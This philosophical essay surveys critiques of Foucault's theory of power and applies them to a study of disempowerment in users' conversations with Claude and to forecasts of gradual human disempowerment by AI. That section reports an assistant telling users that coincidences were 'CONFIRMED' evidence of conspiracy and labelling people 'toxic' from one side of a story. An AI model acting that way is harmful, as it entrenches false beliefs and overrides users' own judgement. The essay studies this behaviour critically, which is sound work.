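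Some relativism also remains, since it is unclear whether anyone can judge one regime of truth to be better than another. Habermas held that a framework has to prove itself in the practices it makes possible, and that people can learn from the results and replace it with a better one. Visker replied that this would require a decisive test between regimes in every case, and he saw no compelling reason to believe that such a test is always available. But he did not claim that the lack of a proof settled the matter in Foucault's favor. On Visker's reading, genealogists can show that criminologists made mistakes by the rules of criminology, or point out what those rules exclude, but it is much harder for genealogists to say that their own rules are better.

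### Where a belief came from

According to Visker, Habermas repeatedly accused Foucault of the genetic fallacy, here the mistake of concluding that a belief is false merely from how it arose. Criminology developed alongside the prison, and Foucault seemed to infer from this that criminology was unsound. But a belief with a poor origin can still be true, as when a detective names the right culprit by a lucky guess.

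The distinction between a belief's origin and its truth helps defend Foucault against the charge of relativism. His books may exist because of political struggles over prisons and asylums and still be accurate. But a criminologist can say the same of his own work. If an origin in power is enough to discredit a body of knowledge, it discredits Foucault's genealogies as well as criminology. Otherwise, someone still has to examine the evidence for each.

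A belief's origin can still be a reason to doubt it if the origin shows that the belief would have arisen whether or not it was true. Suppose a prison psychologist recommends further treatment after every examination, whatever the prisoner says or does. Discovering this removes the reason to trust the recommendation, though it does not show that any particular prisoner is well. The same argument undermines the genealogist's own claims only if his method would also have produced them whether or not they were true.

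Foucault would have needed detailed evidence of this kind, and Habermas made a related demand. He thought Foucault had shown only that institutions can use psychology and similar sciences to discipline people. To prove that power and knowledge are inseparable, Foucault would have had to show that strategies of power shaped the concepts these sciences use to describe people, and so what their theories could mean. Foucault's early work on how doctors look at patients suggested such an argument, but he did not return to it. Habermas added that by the 1970s many researchers in the human sciences were trying to interpret or criticise social life instead of treating people as objects to control. Even a successful argument about criminology would not cover their work.

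Foucault also used an argument from origins to support his own work. He held that genealogy draws strength from "subjugated knowledges", the experience of psychiatric patients, prisoners, nurses and warders that official science dismisses as naive. He had helped to gather such knowledge himself. *El Foucault de Habermas bajo sospecha* (Benente, 2012) recounts that in 1971 he helped found a group through which prisoners could make conditions in French prisons known, and that the group used his home as its postal address.

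Habermas compared this with an argument by the young Georg Lukács, a Marxist philosopher who thought that workers' position in production allowed them to see society without ideological bias. Lukács could say this because he believed that history was making the workers' interest the interest of humanity. Foucault didn't believe that. He thought that people who overthrow one form of power establish another, so those who rebel against the experts will later become experts themselves. Habermas was right that being oppressed does not make anyone's claims true, and to think so would be the genetic fallacy in reverse. But patients may well know what happens on a ward at night when the doctors have gone home, which is a good reason to ask them even without a theory of history like Lukács's.

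### Which Foucault Habermas criticised

In *Habermas, Foucault and Nietzsche*, Biebricher (2005) argued that the charges rest on a misreading. Habermas assumed that Foucault wanted genealogy to be a kind of super-science, more objective than the human sciences it would replace. Biebricher thought this ambition belonged to Foucault's earlier method, archaeology, which he practised as a detached observer of past systems of knowledge. As a genealogist, Foucault admitted that he stood inside the relations of power he described, and made only modest claims from his own perspective. He combined documents with exaggeration, suggestive comparisons and sweeping generalisations to unsettle his readers. He once said that he had written only fictions, but added that this did not mean truth was absent from them.

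If Biebricher is right, the charges of presentism and relativism lose much of their force. They were supposed to expose a gap between Foucault's ambitions and his results, but Biebricher accepted that Foucault would have admitted to some of both. This defence leaves Foucault open to other objections, however. On Biebricher's account, Foucault did not argue that his version of history was better than others, and relied on rhetoric to make it more appealing. Habermas had already written that if genealogy is superior only in driving out its rivals, it is no more than a political campaign among theories. Readers who learn that a historian exaggerates for effect also have a reason to discount what he tells them.

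The documentary part of genealogy is easier to defend. Biebricher separates it from the rhetoric and says it rests largely on sources others can check. Records of how people once punished criminals can show that present practice is not the only possible one. That conclusion depends on ordinary historical evidence, and a genealogist can call it true without contradicting himself.

Benente took a similar view of the whole dispute, arguing that many of Habermas's criticisms are correct but apply only to Foucault as Habermas presents him. The two men hardly knew each other. Benente writes that Habermas lectured at the Collège de France in Paris in March 1983. By Veyne's account, Foucault did not sit through even the first lecture. They had dinner that evening and never met again. Foucault died in June 1984, before a planned seminar in Berkeley that would have brought them together.

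In an obituary article that year, Habermas wrote that perhaps he had not understood Foucault well. He wrote this before the book, which set out the charges at length, so it was not a later softening. In the same article he repeated his main objection, that Foucault's critique of power lacked the standards it needed, and suggested that this contradiction might have drawn Foucault back, in his last writings, to the Enlightenment tradition he had attacked. Habermas later told Biebricher that he had read the second and third volumes of *The History of Sexuality*, which appeared shortly before his own book, but as of 2005 he had not written about them.

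### Values without a defence

These replies do least to answer the charge of cryptonormativism. Foucault mocked the left-wing dogma that power is always evil and the people under it always good, and he denied that there was a "right side", yet he wrote as a dissident. Habermas compared him with Weber and Marx. Weber had chosen his values without claiming to prove them, but he declared them openly and kept them separate from his analysis. Marx judged bourgeois society by its own ideals. Foucault neither declared his values nor appealed to those of the society he criticised. Habermas quoted Fraser's question about why anyone should resist domination, and added that without an answer people might just as well adapt to it.

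Like Fraser, Habermas argued that Foucault's accusations relied on the moral language Foucault rejected. He also noticed how often Foucault's descriptions focus on a body in pain. He thought that pain could motivate people to resist but could not justify their resistance. Foucault could not have found the justification in human nature either, because in 1977 he rejected the idea that a pure desire or a spontaneous madness lies beneath power and can be released.

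How damaging this is depends on what kind of justification a critic needs. Wolf, in *Foucault's Ethics of Power*, breaks Habermas's objection into three claims. The first is that Foucault denies objective, universal truth. The second is that only something universal can ultimately justify standards of criticism. The third is that Foucault's criticism of particular forms of power therefore lacks justification, and also presupposes a validity that his own analysis denies. Charles Taylor made a similar objection about truth and freedom. Visker's reading casts doubt on the first claim. The second comes from Habermas's own theory, in which anyone who claims that something is true or right appeals to something beyond their own time and place. Someone who thinks standards can be good enough without a universal justification can reject this second claim.

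Even so, Foucault left his values unstated, and Biebricher's defence makes this a bigger problem, because the more Foucault relied on alarming prose, the more he depended on readers to share values he had not named. He could have named them in a preface. He had, after all, praised Nietzsche for a kind of history that is open about its own slant. Critics could then have asked him to justify those values, but they can ask that of any social critic, including one who has no doubts about truth.

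## Whether domination presupposes freedom, truth and real interests

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought the values Foucault left unstated were freedom and truth. In his 1984 essay *Foucault on freedom and truth*, Taylor pointed out that Foucault's histories seem to bring evils to light, but that Foucault refused the natural conclusion that overcoming these evils would promote some good. *Bienes ocultos. Verdad y libertad en Michel Foucault* (Cincunegui, 2015) explains that Taylor believes everyone is guided by some idea of the good, whether or not they state it.

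Fraser had asked Foucault for a reason to oppose domination, whereas Taylor made a claim about what the word means. He argued that anyone who calls something domination must accept that its victims could be freer and that, where it deceives them, they could learn the truth. If he is right, Foucault contradicted himself whenever he described power and denied that people can be liberated from it.

### Imposition and illusion

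Taylor's argument about freedom starts from the premise that "something must be imposed on someone if there is to be domination". The imposition has to go against something the person wants or is trying to do, and it has to matter. *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom* (Patton, 1989) gives the example that a person who cannot get a favourite brand of soap powder loses less than a person who cannot visit their family. If an arrangement frustrates people's purposes, one can at least imagine removing it, and removing it would liberate them. Taylor concludes that talk of power makes no sense without the idea of liberation.

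Taylor's argument applies to power without a holder as much as to a tyrant's power, because it requires only that somebody suffers the power. He agreed with Foucault that power can operate without anyone consciously intending it.

It also proves less than it seems to. On Taylor's reading, Foucault thought that systems of power exist wherever there is human society, so that people can only move from one to another. This rules out a life without any power, but it doesn't rule out release from a particular imposition. Someone can pay off a debt even if nobody in a modern economy lives without owing anything. Taylor's argument catches Foucault only if Foucault denied that people can be released from anything, and a man who campaigned over conditions in French prisons can hardly have believed that. (Whether the next system is any better is a further question, about how to compare regimes.)

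According to Taylor, Foucault thinks modern power is strong partly because it is disguised as science, fulfilment or even liberation. For example, people who believe they have a natural sexuality buried under prohibitions expect to become free by throwing off the prohibitions. If Foucault is right, an image of a healthy, fulfilled sexual being still controls them. Taylor infers that seeing through this image would free them, and that this would be liberation through truth. He thinks Foucault cannot consistently accept this, because Foucault holds that each system of power defines its own version of truth.

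Habermas would argue that Foucault was not entitled to claim that his own books were true. Taylor argues that Foucault also needs the idea of truth to describe power, because power works through disguise and a disguise has to hide something. This is correct where power depends on disguise, but it often doesn't. The Panopticon, for example, works openly, and learning more about it does not make an inmate freer.

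### Power over people who can act

Patton replied that Taylor had refuted a theory Foucault didn't hold. Taylor uses "power" and "domination" interchangeably, while Patton distinguishes them in steps. Power-to, the ability to do something, is the basic notion because people need it to control others. A teacher who lacks the ability to control an unruly class, for example, has no power over it. Some power-over is "extractive", a term Patton takes from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson for the ability to use other people's capacities for one's own benefit, as slave-owners do. Domination results when such relations settle into a stable, unequal system that its victims cannot reverse.

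In a late essay, "The Subject and Power" (1982), Foucault defined power-over as action on the actions of others. Because the definition does not mention thwarted desires, it covers forming people's desires as well as frustrating them. But it requires that the people acted on can respond in more than one way. Dragging a man out of a room is not an exercise of power in this sense, though threatening to drag him out may be. This kind of power therefore exists only where people remain free to act, whereas Taylor had assumed that power and freedom are opposites.

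Foucault's claim that power needs people who can choose came after the books that Taylor criticised, but Patton argues that those books contain the same idea in other words. For example, the discipline that makes workers more skilled and easier to control has to work on forces that their bodies already have. The two ideas are similar, but Patton explains "force" as only a capacity to affect and be affected, which a billiard ball also has, so the earlier books don't yet make the claim about choice.

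Patton also widens the meaning of freedom by counting internal limits on it as well as interference from others. People's fears, habits and ideas of what is normal determine which actions they can consider. In one of his examples, a man re-examines his assumptions about masculinity and drops judgements about normal behaviour. Laws, schools and sciences help to keep such judgements in place. Patton cites the philosopher Ian Hacking, who dated the invention of multiple personality to about 1875 and argued that new categories make new kinds of people possible. People adopt some of these identities freely, such as membership of a religious sect, while authorities impose others, such as "juvenile in moral danger". In Patton's view, Foucault's histories help to widen the range of things a person can be by showing that some limits people take to be necessary came about by accident.

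All this refutes the charge of incoherence, but it still relies on the kind of good Taylor was asking about. Patton ends by recommending that people regain the power to define themselves, which he calls empowerment and an increase in freedom. The growth of capacities can't be his whole standard, because discipline also increases capacities. A critic has to say which capacities matter, and Taylor tried to do that by insisting on significant purposes.

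The freedom in Foucault's definition is also very thin. Schubert's *Freedom as Critique* describes early critics of Foucault, including Taylor, as objecting that power determines his subjects so thoroughly that freedom and resistance become inconceivable. Foucault's definition guarantees that people have several possible responses, but someone may have these and still be unable to question the categories within which she chooses.

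On truth, Patton argues that Foucault wanted to show that the claims to truth made about people's sexual nature are unjustified, and that how to live as a sexual being is a matter of choice. He denies that Foucault wanted to expose modern sexuality as a distortion of something truer. Someone who rejects absolute truth can still accept ordinary truths. But Patton's reading still supports most of Taylor's argument. People who find out that their sexual identity is not a fact of nature have learned something true, and Patton allows that one might describe their new awareness of what they could change as a liberation. He says that Foucault's strategy rests on nominalism, the assumption that such categories are human constructions, and not on another truth. Yet nominalism is a claim about what exists, and it could be false. The same problem arises for Freyenhagen, who says that one effect of domination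 is that people accept power relations "as if" they were inevitable and fixed, which implies that they are mistaken.

### What doesn't fit

The American political theorist William Connolly had already answered Taylor in 1985, in *Taylor, Foucault, and Otherness*. He objected that Taylor judged Foucault by Taylor's own picture of the self, in which people become freer as they describe more truthfully what matters to them. In Foucault's rival picture, human beings aren't designed to fit any particular way of life, so whatever turns them into responsible, self-governing adults also leaves something in them that doesn't fit. Societies tend to treat this remainder, which Connolly called otherness, as sickness, madness or vice, and genealogy draws attention to it.

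Connolly's argument is a good answer to Taylor's premise about imposition, because it explains how an arrangement can be imposed on people who have no prior plan of life for it to frustrate. A left-handed child whose teachers make her write with her right hand has no philosophy of handwriting, but something in her still resists. Connolly also recasts a supposed contradiction as a disagreement about what human beings are like, which is the real difference between Taylor and Foucault.

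However, a misfit between a person and a way of life isn't necessarily an injustice. A violent temper also fits badly into most ways of life, and few people think that society should make room for it. Connolly needs a judgement about which parts of people deserve room before he can say that the left-handed child deserves better and the violent man doesn't. He also presents as true his claim that every way of life leaves a remainder. So Taylor's argument that Foucault's words make no sense fails, but neither reply answers his question about what good Foucault was defending.

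### Lukes's three dimensions

People can at least feel Connolly's remainder. It is harder to know what to say about people whose wants have been shaped so well that they feel no resistance. Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, had made them central to *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Lukes held that one party exercises power over another by affecting them contrary to their interests. He distinguished three views of power, each requiring an investigator to look for it in more places than the one before.

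Lukes associated the one-dimensional view with the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who studied disputes over issues such as urban redevelopment and schools in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded who got their way. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can stop a dispute from reaching a decision, for example by keeping a complaint off the council's agenda. Their two-dimensional view covers such cases, but only if somebody has a grievance to suppress. Lukes's three-dimensional view adds the power to prevent grievances by shaping what people want and what they think possible.

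One of Lukes's examples came from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago introduced controls in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had built, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up. Lukes thought it safe to assume that the people of Gary would rather not be poisoned.

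Gary is an easy case, because hardly anyone wants dirty air for its own sake. For harder cases Lukes appealed to real interests, meaning what people would choose with relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of the power in question. He thought there could be evidence of what they would choose. In India, for example, some low-caste people who had seemed to accept their position converted to other religions when they got the chance.

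### The contented subject

Suppose a family has trained a housekeeper from childhood to serve it, and she says she is content and wouldn't want another life. If a critic can appeal only to what she says she wants, he cannot object, however carefully the family shaped her wants. If he says her real interests differ from what she wants, he overrules her judgment about her own life.

Lukes's definition is meant to avoid this choice by letting what the housekeeper would say under better conditions overrule what she says now. But the critic has to specify those conditions, and it isn't obvious how. He may want to remove the family's influence, but perhaps not that of her church, or of the school that would teach her about other lives. If he removes every influence, there is nobody left to ask. This problem is worse for anyone who agrees with Foucault that power forms people in the first place.

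Overruling the housekeeper is less sinister than it sounds, though, if it means only disagreeing with her, as friends do when they tell one another they are making a mistake. The danger begins when the critic can act on his opinion, for example by running her re-education. The chapter *‘Critique will be the art of voluntary inservitude’* attributes to Foucault the worry that a universal norm of freedom becomes something people "have to be disciplined into achieving".

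Lukes revised his theory in 2005, in a second edition that kept the original text and added two chapters. He described power as a capacity, which people can have without using it. He also accepted that power over others can serve their interests, as a good teacher's does, so his 1974 definition had covered only domination. He admitted that he had written as if each party had a single set of interests, when people have many and they conflict. He denied that there is a final list of real interests, because what an investigator counts as one depends on a purpose and framework that the investigator must defend. He still insisted that power can mislead people about what is good for them, and he borrowed a phrase from Spinoza to describe the dominated as less free to live as their nature and judgement dictate.

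Lukes separated power from domination, which was the correction Patton had demanded of Taylor. But Lukes didn't escape the dilemma, because a person's nature and judgement can conflict. The housekeeper judges that she should stay. A critic who says her nature dictates something else needs an account of her nature, and once he has admitted that other frameworks are possible, she can ask why she should prefer his.

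### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced a version of this dilemma in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of people's conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. Sharma and McCain gave Anthropic as their affiliation, and the other two authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They called a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. By values they meant deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences, and they held that each person has to discover these for themselves.

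The definition is deliberately narrow. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she uses GPS has lost a skill without becoming disempowered. Deferring to another person is not disempowering in itself. A person is also not disempowered in this sense merely because her circumstances fall short of what she values, for instance when she values close friendships but her friends have all moved away.

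Transcripts rarely show a person's deepest values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about the illness. That control makes disempowerment possible even if the doctor never abuses it.

The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical exchanges. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for their potential for each of three distortions, as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion at the severe level includes confirming a user's delusions. Value judgement distortion includes users handing over their moral judgements entirely, and action distortion covers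 users letting the assistant make many of their decisions. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or action on a false belief. Software grouped and summarised the conversations so the researchers could describe patterns without reading private chats.

Sharma and colleagues also used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This pattern changed for two of the categories when conversations showed signs of actual harm.

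| Distortion | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened, share of conversations | User ratings where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average |
| Value judgement | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found | Well below average |
| Action | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% | Well below average |

The rates are low, but many people use these assistants. Assuming 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 76,000 would involve severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also varies greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

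The figures are rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They also examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed a user who regretted taking the assistant's advice and never came back to say so.

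The ratings are also hard to interpret. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same question. People who rate conversations are also not typical users. The finding shows that approval and disempowerment potential went together in this sample, but not that users approved because the assistant was taking over their judgement. Some of the low ratings in the last column are unsurprising, since regret was one of the signs the model used to identify harm.

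### What makes an exchange disempowering

The users were pleased and gave high ratings, but Sharma and colleagues say that some of these users were losing something. This puts the researchers in the critic's position. Their justification for the claim differs among the three distortions.

We can judge false beliefs by the standard of truth, without a theory of anyone's real interests. In one group of conversations, the assistant told users that ordinary technical glitches and coincidences were "CONFIRMED" evidence of a conspiracy against them. Some users acted on such beliefs by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret. Their satisfaction doesn't justify what the assistant did, because it depended on the error. This supports Taylor's claim that some truths free people from illusion. It also supports Patton's more cautious version, because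 we don't need to know the full truth about a user's life to object that the assistant had no grounds for certainty.

A false belief isn't disempowering in itself. Everyone has inaccurate beliefs, and a user who gets the height of a mountain wrong has lost very little. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by degree but don't specify in their definition which errors matter. Taylor's requirement of significant purposes would help here. A false belief disempowers people when it prevents them from achieving an important purpose, such as keeping their family safe or staying on speaking terms with relatives.

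Sharma and colleagues can often judge actions by what the users themselves later thought of them. Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". They had asked for the messages, so Taylor's model of power as imposition doesn't fit the moment when they pressed send, but it does fit how they saw the matter afterwards. Regret is a good standard because it avoids overruling anyone, but it is fallible, since a person may regret an honest message because it was badly received. Sharma and colleagues count regret as evidence of disempowerment, but they don't count its absence as evidence against, because people can be disempowered without noticing. That is reasonable only if there is other evidence of a problem, such as a false belief, because otherwise no contented user could ever prove them wrong.

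Value judgements are the hardest case. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and the assistant answered with labels such as "toxic" and "narcissistic". Part of the problem is again truth, because the assistant had usually heard only one side. But the ratings mostly recorded users handing the judgement over, and the researchers found no sign in the 1.5 million conversations that anyone had ended up with values that weren't their own. Calling these conversations "disempowering" assumes that people have authentic values to discover. Foucault attacked the same idea as applied to sex. If upbringing and institutions formed a user's values before she used the assistant, it is unclear why those values should count as authentic and the assistant's influence as a distortion.

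One answer is that she can compare the two influences and say which she stands by. That would be a weaker standard than authenticity, and it would let her choose the assistant. Sharma and colleagues admit that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A user might believe nothing false, know how the assistant works, and be glad to let it decide whom she should forgive. She would be in much the same position as the housekeeper. A critic who calls her disempowered has to hold that people ought to make their own moral judgements even if they would rather not. Taylor held something like this. Patton reports that he saw the person who judges her own desires and takes responsibility for her actions as an achievement of Western civilisation. Sharma and colleagues rely on a similar ideal when they say that each person must discover their own values, but don't argue for it.

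## What evidence could count against the claim that power is everywhere

Anyone who claims that contented people have lost power needs a way to find out if the claim is wrong. Foucault's critics doubt that he had one. On his account, obedience shows that discipline has worked, and rebellion shows that power always meets resistance. The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it, and "power is everywhere" doesn't seem falsifiable.

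The claim that power is everywhere relies on a definition of power and states a general thesis about human relations. Foucault supports it with many claims about particular prisons, schools and armies. Critics cannot test the definition, but they can test the thesis once somebody has narrowed it, and they can check the historical claims against the archives.

### A definition, a thesis and a history

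In Foucault's late definition, people exercise power when they act on the actions of others. No observation could refute this, just as none could refute the definition of a kilometre, but some definitions are more useful than others. In Lukes's example of Gary, Indiana, an investigator who counts only the winners of council votes will find nobody exercising power over the town's dirty air, because the issue didn't come up. With a broader definition, she can find the steel company's power. Foucault's definition is so broad that it also covers a friend who recommends a film. To explain why the air stayed dirty, she would have to narrow it again.

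The general thesis that every human relation involves power is almost trivially true on the late definition, since people who have anything to do with each other affect each other's actions. It becomes testable if "power" means something narrower, such as the ability to get one's way to someone else's disadvantage. Suppose two neighbours lend each other tools. An investigator can check whether one of them usually gives way, whether either is afraid to refuse, and who pays when a drill breaks. If she finds no sign of such power, the thesis is false in this narrower sense. If she insists that the power must be too subtle to detect, no evidence can count against the thesis, but she also learns nothing about the neighbours from it. She could still adopt the research rule of looking for power in every relation, and judge that rule by what it helps her find.

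Historical claims can be checked against records. Foucault wrote that new laws around 1800 made detention the main penalty, and that disciplinary mechanisms thereby "colonized the legal institution". Statutes and court records complicate the claim about detention. Britain went on transporting convicts to Australia and hanging people in public until 1868, and France guillotined people in public until 1939. A defender can reply that executions were by then rare compared with prison sentences, which a historian can check by counting both. Testing the claim about discipline requires evidence of how prisons ran from day to day, because warders may not have followed the printed regulations.

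The German philosopher Axel Honneth raises similar objections in *The Critique of Power* (1991, first published in German in 1985). He complains that Foucault treats the prison as a model for factories and other organisations that people join by contract. Workers, unlike prisoners, can resign, so anyone who thinks discipline works the same way in both places has to show that this makes little difference to how people behave. Honneth also doubts Foucault's claim that the training and examination of bodies produced the human "soul". He finds it unclear whether Foucault means people's inner life itself or only their idea of it. Either claim would be hard to reconcile with Augustine's *Confessions*, a detailed record of his inner life from around 400. Foucault did say that he meant something other than the soul of Christian theology. If he meant only the personality that officials describe in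 case files, the claim is plausible but much less surprising.

A historical claim can also hold for one period but not the next. Fraser (2003), in *From Discipline to Flexibilization?*, rereads Foucault as a theorist of "fordism", her term for the mass production, mass consumption and national welfare states of the years between the First World War and the fall of Communism. On this reading, his account assumes that regulation is national, that welfare agencies and similar bodies outside the market carry it out, and that it controls people by teaching them to govern themselves. Fraser thought none of these assumptions still held in 2003. American insurers were replacing long talking therapies with drugs, and American prisons, some privately run, were marked more by gangs and rape than by self-examination.

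Foucault dated the rise of discipline much earlier than Fraser does, so she treats the early clinics and prisons as trial runs. Fraser's version is open to new counterevidence, such as a return to prisons that patiently train inmates to supervise themselves, although changing a theory's dates can sometimes protect it from evidence. Fraser concludes only that power now works differently, so Foucault's description of discipline can fail while the general thesis that power is everywhere survives.

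### Why the prison survived its failure

*Discipline and Punish* asks why prisons lasted when they plainly failed to reduce crime. Foucault answers that the failure was useful because prisons sorted lawbreakers and made some of them into a distinct group of delinquents, whom the authorities could watch and use. Brenner (1994), in *Foucault's new functionalism*, calls this a textbook functionalist explanation, one that explains a practice by its beneficial effects.

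The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster distrusted such explanations. His 1983 book *Sour Grapes* discusses Foucault in a section on "the obsessional search for meaning", the habit of assuming that whatever happens must serve some purpose. Elster traces the habit partly to Christian theology, which had to justify pain and sin. The same chapter, *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, describes a related mistake. Some states come about only when nobody is trying to produce them, as sleep often comes to an insomniac who has given up on it, and people are tempted to attribute even these to somebody's design.

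Elster objects that the effects of a practice come after it, so they can't explain why it exists or continues unless something links them back to its causes. In biology, natural selection provides that link. Thick fur keeps a fox warm, warm foxes leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit thick fur. Social practices don't reproduce biologically, so anyone who explains one by its effects has to find another mechanism. According to the London Review of Books, Elster's *Explaining Technical Change* is organised around the question of where causal, functional and intentional explanations each belong among physics, biology and the study of society.

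Ordinary evidence could support Foucault's explanation of the prison. For example, he mentions that the police recruited delinquents as informers. If police chiefs defended the prisons for that reason, their letters and budget requests might show it, and his explanation would then be a good one. But it would also depend on people who knew what they were doing, so strengthening it this way would make it less of an account of a strategy without a strategist.

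Without such evidence, prisons may just as well have stayed open because governments had already paid for the buildings, nobody had a better idea, or the public wanted criminals to suffer. One could try to test this by looking at places where the police stopped relying on informers. If the prisons there stayed full, their usefulness to the police wasn't what had kept them open.

Brenner attributes to Foucault what Elster calls the "Strong Functional Paradigm", the assumption that every institution has a function that explains its presence. No effect of an institution would count as evidence against this assumption, because someone who holds it can call any effect the function. They could say that prisons exist to reduce crime or, if prisons turn out to breed criminals, that they exist to do that.

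This criticism is unfair to parts of the book. Brenner grants that Foucault rejected the idea, common in earlier functionalist sociology, that a society's needs bring about their own satisfaction. Foucault also names occasions when institutions took up discipline, including epidemics, the invention of the rifle and Prussia's victories. An army that copies Prussian drill because Prussia keeps winning has learned from the effects of drill, which is the kind of link Elster asks for. So Foucault has a mechanism for the spread of drill but not for the survival of the prison. Schliesser, in *Jon Elster's Sour Grapes*, finds both Elster's treatment of Foucault and his attack on explanation by consequences less compelling than the rest of Elster's book.

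### From struggle to system

Honneth finds a similar gap in Foucault's larger historical account. Foucault had started from a picture of society as a continual struggle between people with opposed aims. In *Discipline and Punish*, however, hospitals, schools and workshops that had each developed their own discipline join into a self-regulating network during the eighteenth century. Honneth points out that Foucault doesn't say which groups linked them or which institution coordinated the result. Foucault instead describes society as increasing its control in response to two problems, a larger and more mobile population and a more complex and costly system of production. Honneth concludes that Foucault had replaced his theory of struggle with a systems theory, which explains social change as a system's adaptation to its environment and in which even the dominant classes merely carry out the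 process.

Elster's objection applies here as well, because a society may badly need more control and fail to get it. Foucault's two problems, growing populations and growing industries, at least allow a comparison between countries. His explanation would be weakened if some countries had this growth without a network of disciplinary institutions, or had the network without the growth.

Honneth also asks what Foucault means by calling modern discipline "more effective" than the methods of kings. If effectiveness means preserving a particular social order, the two can't be ranked, because they preserved different orders. If it means the amount of control, comparing them requires a single scale for all societies, which Honneth thinks Foucault assumed without saying so. Historians could measure parts of it, such as what it cost to guard an inmate or how many people the inspectors reached. But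 combining these into a total amount of power would require deciding how much each one counts, which historical records can't settle.

Foucault did name some of the people involved in punishment. *A Brief Summary of The Punitive Society* describes lectures in which he explained the English case by capitalists' fears for their goods and machinery, which were now within reach of the workers who handled them. "Moral societies" then appeared, which detected crimes and, more importantly, attacked moral faults. Even *Discipline and Punish* attributes the disciplinary mechanisms to a "new class power". Honneth's reading is better supported on how hospitals, schools and workshops became linked, which is where the self-regulating system enters the account.

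Brenner adds that the struggles are missing from Foucault's research as well as from his theory. Foucault insisted that resistance accompanies all power but rarely studied any. Brenner mentions one exception, public executions, where crowds sometimes mocked the authorities and made heroes of the condemned. This disorder became so threatening that it helped change how states punished, so in this case a historian can tell power that succeeds from power that fails.

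In his account of the modern prison, Foucault counts delinquency, which looks like defiance, among the things that keep the system going. Brenner argues that this leaves nothing to separate resistance from power. This is the best evidence for the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, because the behavior of law-abiding people and criminals confirms it equally. A follower of Foucault could make the theory testable again by stating in advance what would count as a defeat for the system, such as disorder that forces officials to give up a practice they wanted to keep.

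### Competition as a mechanism

The forecast that people will gradually lose influence to AI also describes an outcome nobody plans, but Kulveit and colleagues explain what would cause it. Firms that replace more people with AI have lower costs and decide faster, so they grow, while their rivals copy them or close. These advantages help to explain why the practice spreads, just as the warmth of fur helps to explain why animals have it.

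Other pressures work in the same direction. Training a person takes years, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, which attracts investors. Labour law makes people expensive to employ, and few comparable rules apply to machines. If employers and students think AI will soon do a job, they stop paying for training in it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

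This meets Elster's demand, at least for firms in competitive markets. Besides, Kulveit and colleagues treat human disempowerment as a side effect of cheap labour, which is useful. They don't claim that disempowerment happens because it is useful itself, and a side effect needs only an ordinary causal explanation.

The mechanism is weaker where uncompetitive organizations survive. A monopoly can keep a large staff for decades, and states seldom disappear. For states, Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on the incentives of rulers who no longer need their citizens' taxes. This explanation isn't functional either, but it depends on how rulers choose to behave.

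Elster's question is harder for Kulveit and colleagues' account of the past. They believe that economies and states serve people fairly well because those systems need people's work. But need alone doesn't produce good treatment, since slave-owners needed their slaves' work. Something else must link the two, such as workers' ability to strike or rulers' expectation that schools will bring in more tax. Kulveit and colleagues also say that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This form of selection would explain why people got enough to live on, but not why they got the vote.

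Researchers could also test the forecast that competition will push firms to drop human oversight. In a trade where AI does the work as well as people and for less money, they could compare firms that keep close oversight with firms that drop it. If the firms that keep it lose customers, the forecast gains support. If they prosper because customers trust them, or because courts and insurers punish unsupervised mistakes, then competition favours keeping people involved.

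### What the labour share could show

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest watching the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. It is about 60% in the United States, and they expect it to drift towards zero as AI takes over.

This prediction applies only once AI can replace most workers and firms have adopted it, so a share that stays near 60% before then proves little. If firms had handed most of their tasks to cheaper machines and the share still held, that would count heavily against the forecast. This could happen if people moved into new kinds of work, as they did after earlier waves of automation, or if customers preferred to deal with people. Kulveit and colleagues expect that new kinds of work won't preserve the share, because AI could do that work too.

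A fall would support them only if it began after firms adopted AI, was largest in the industries that adopted most, and persisted because displaced workers didn't find equally well-paid jobs elsewhere. If it was just as large in industries that use little AI, a better explanation might be weaker unions, production moving abroad or the market power of large companies. The American share had already fallen in the 2000s, well before AI could do much office work, so a drop of a few points means little without these comparisons. Levels also differ between statistical series, partly because statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. Comparing the 60% with a new figure from another series could make it look as if the share had fallen when it hadn't.

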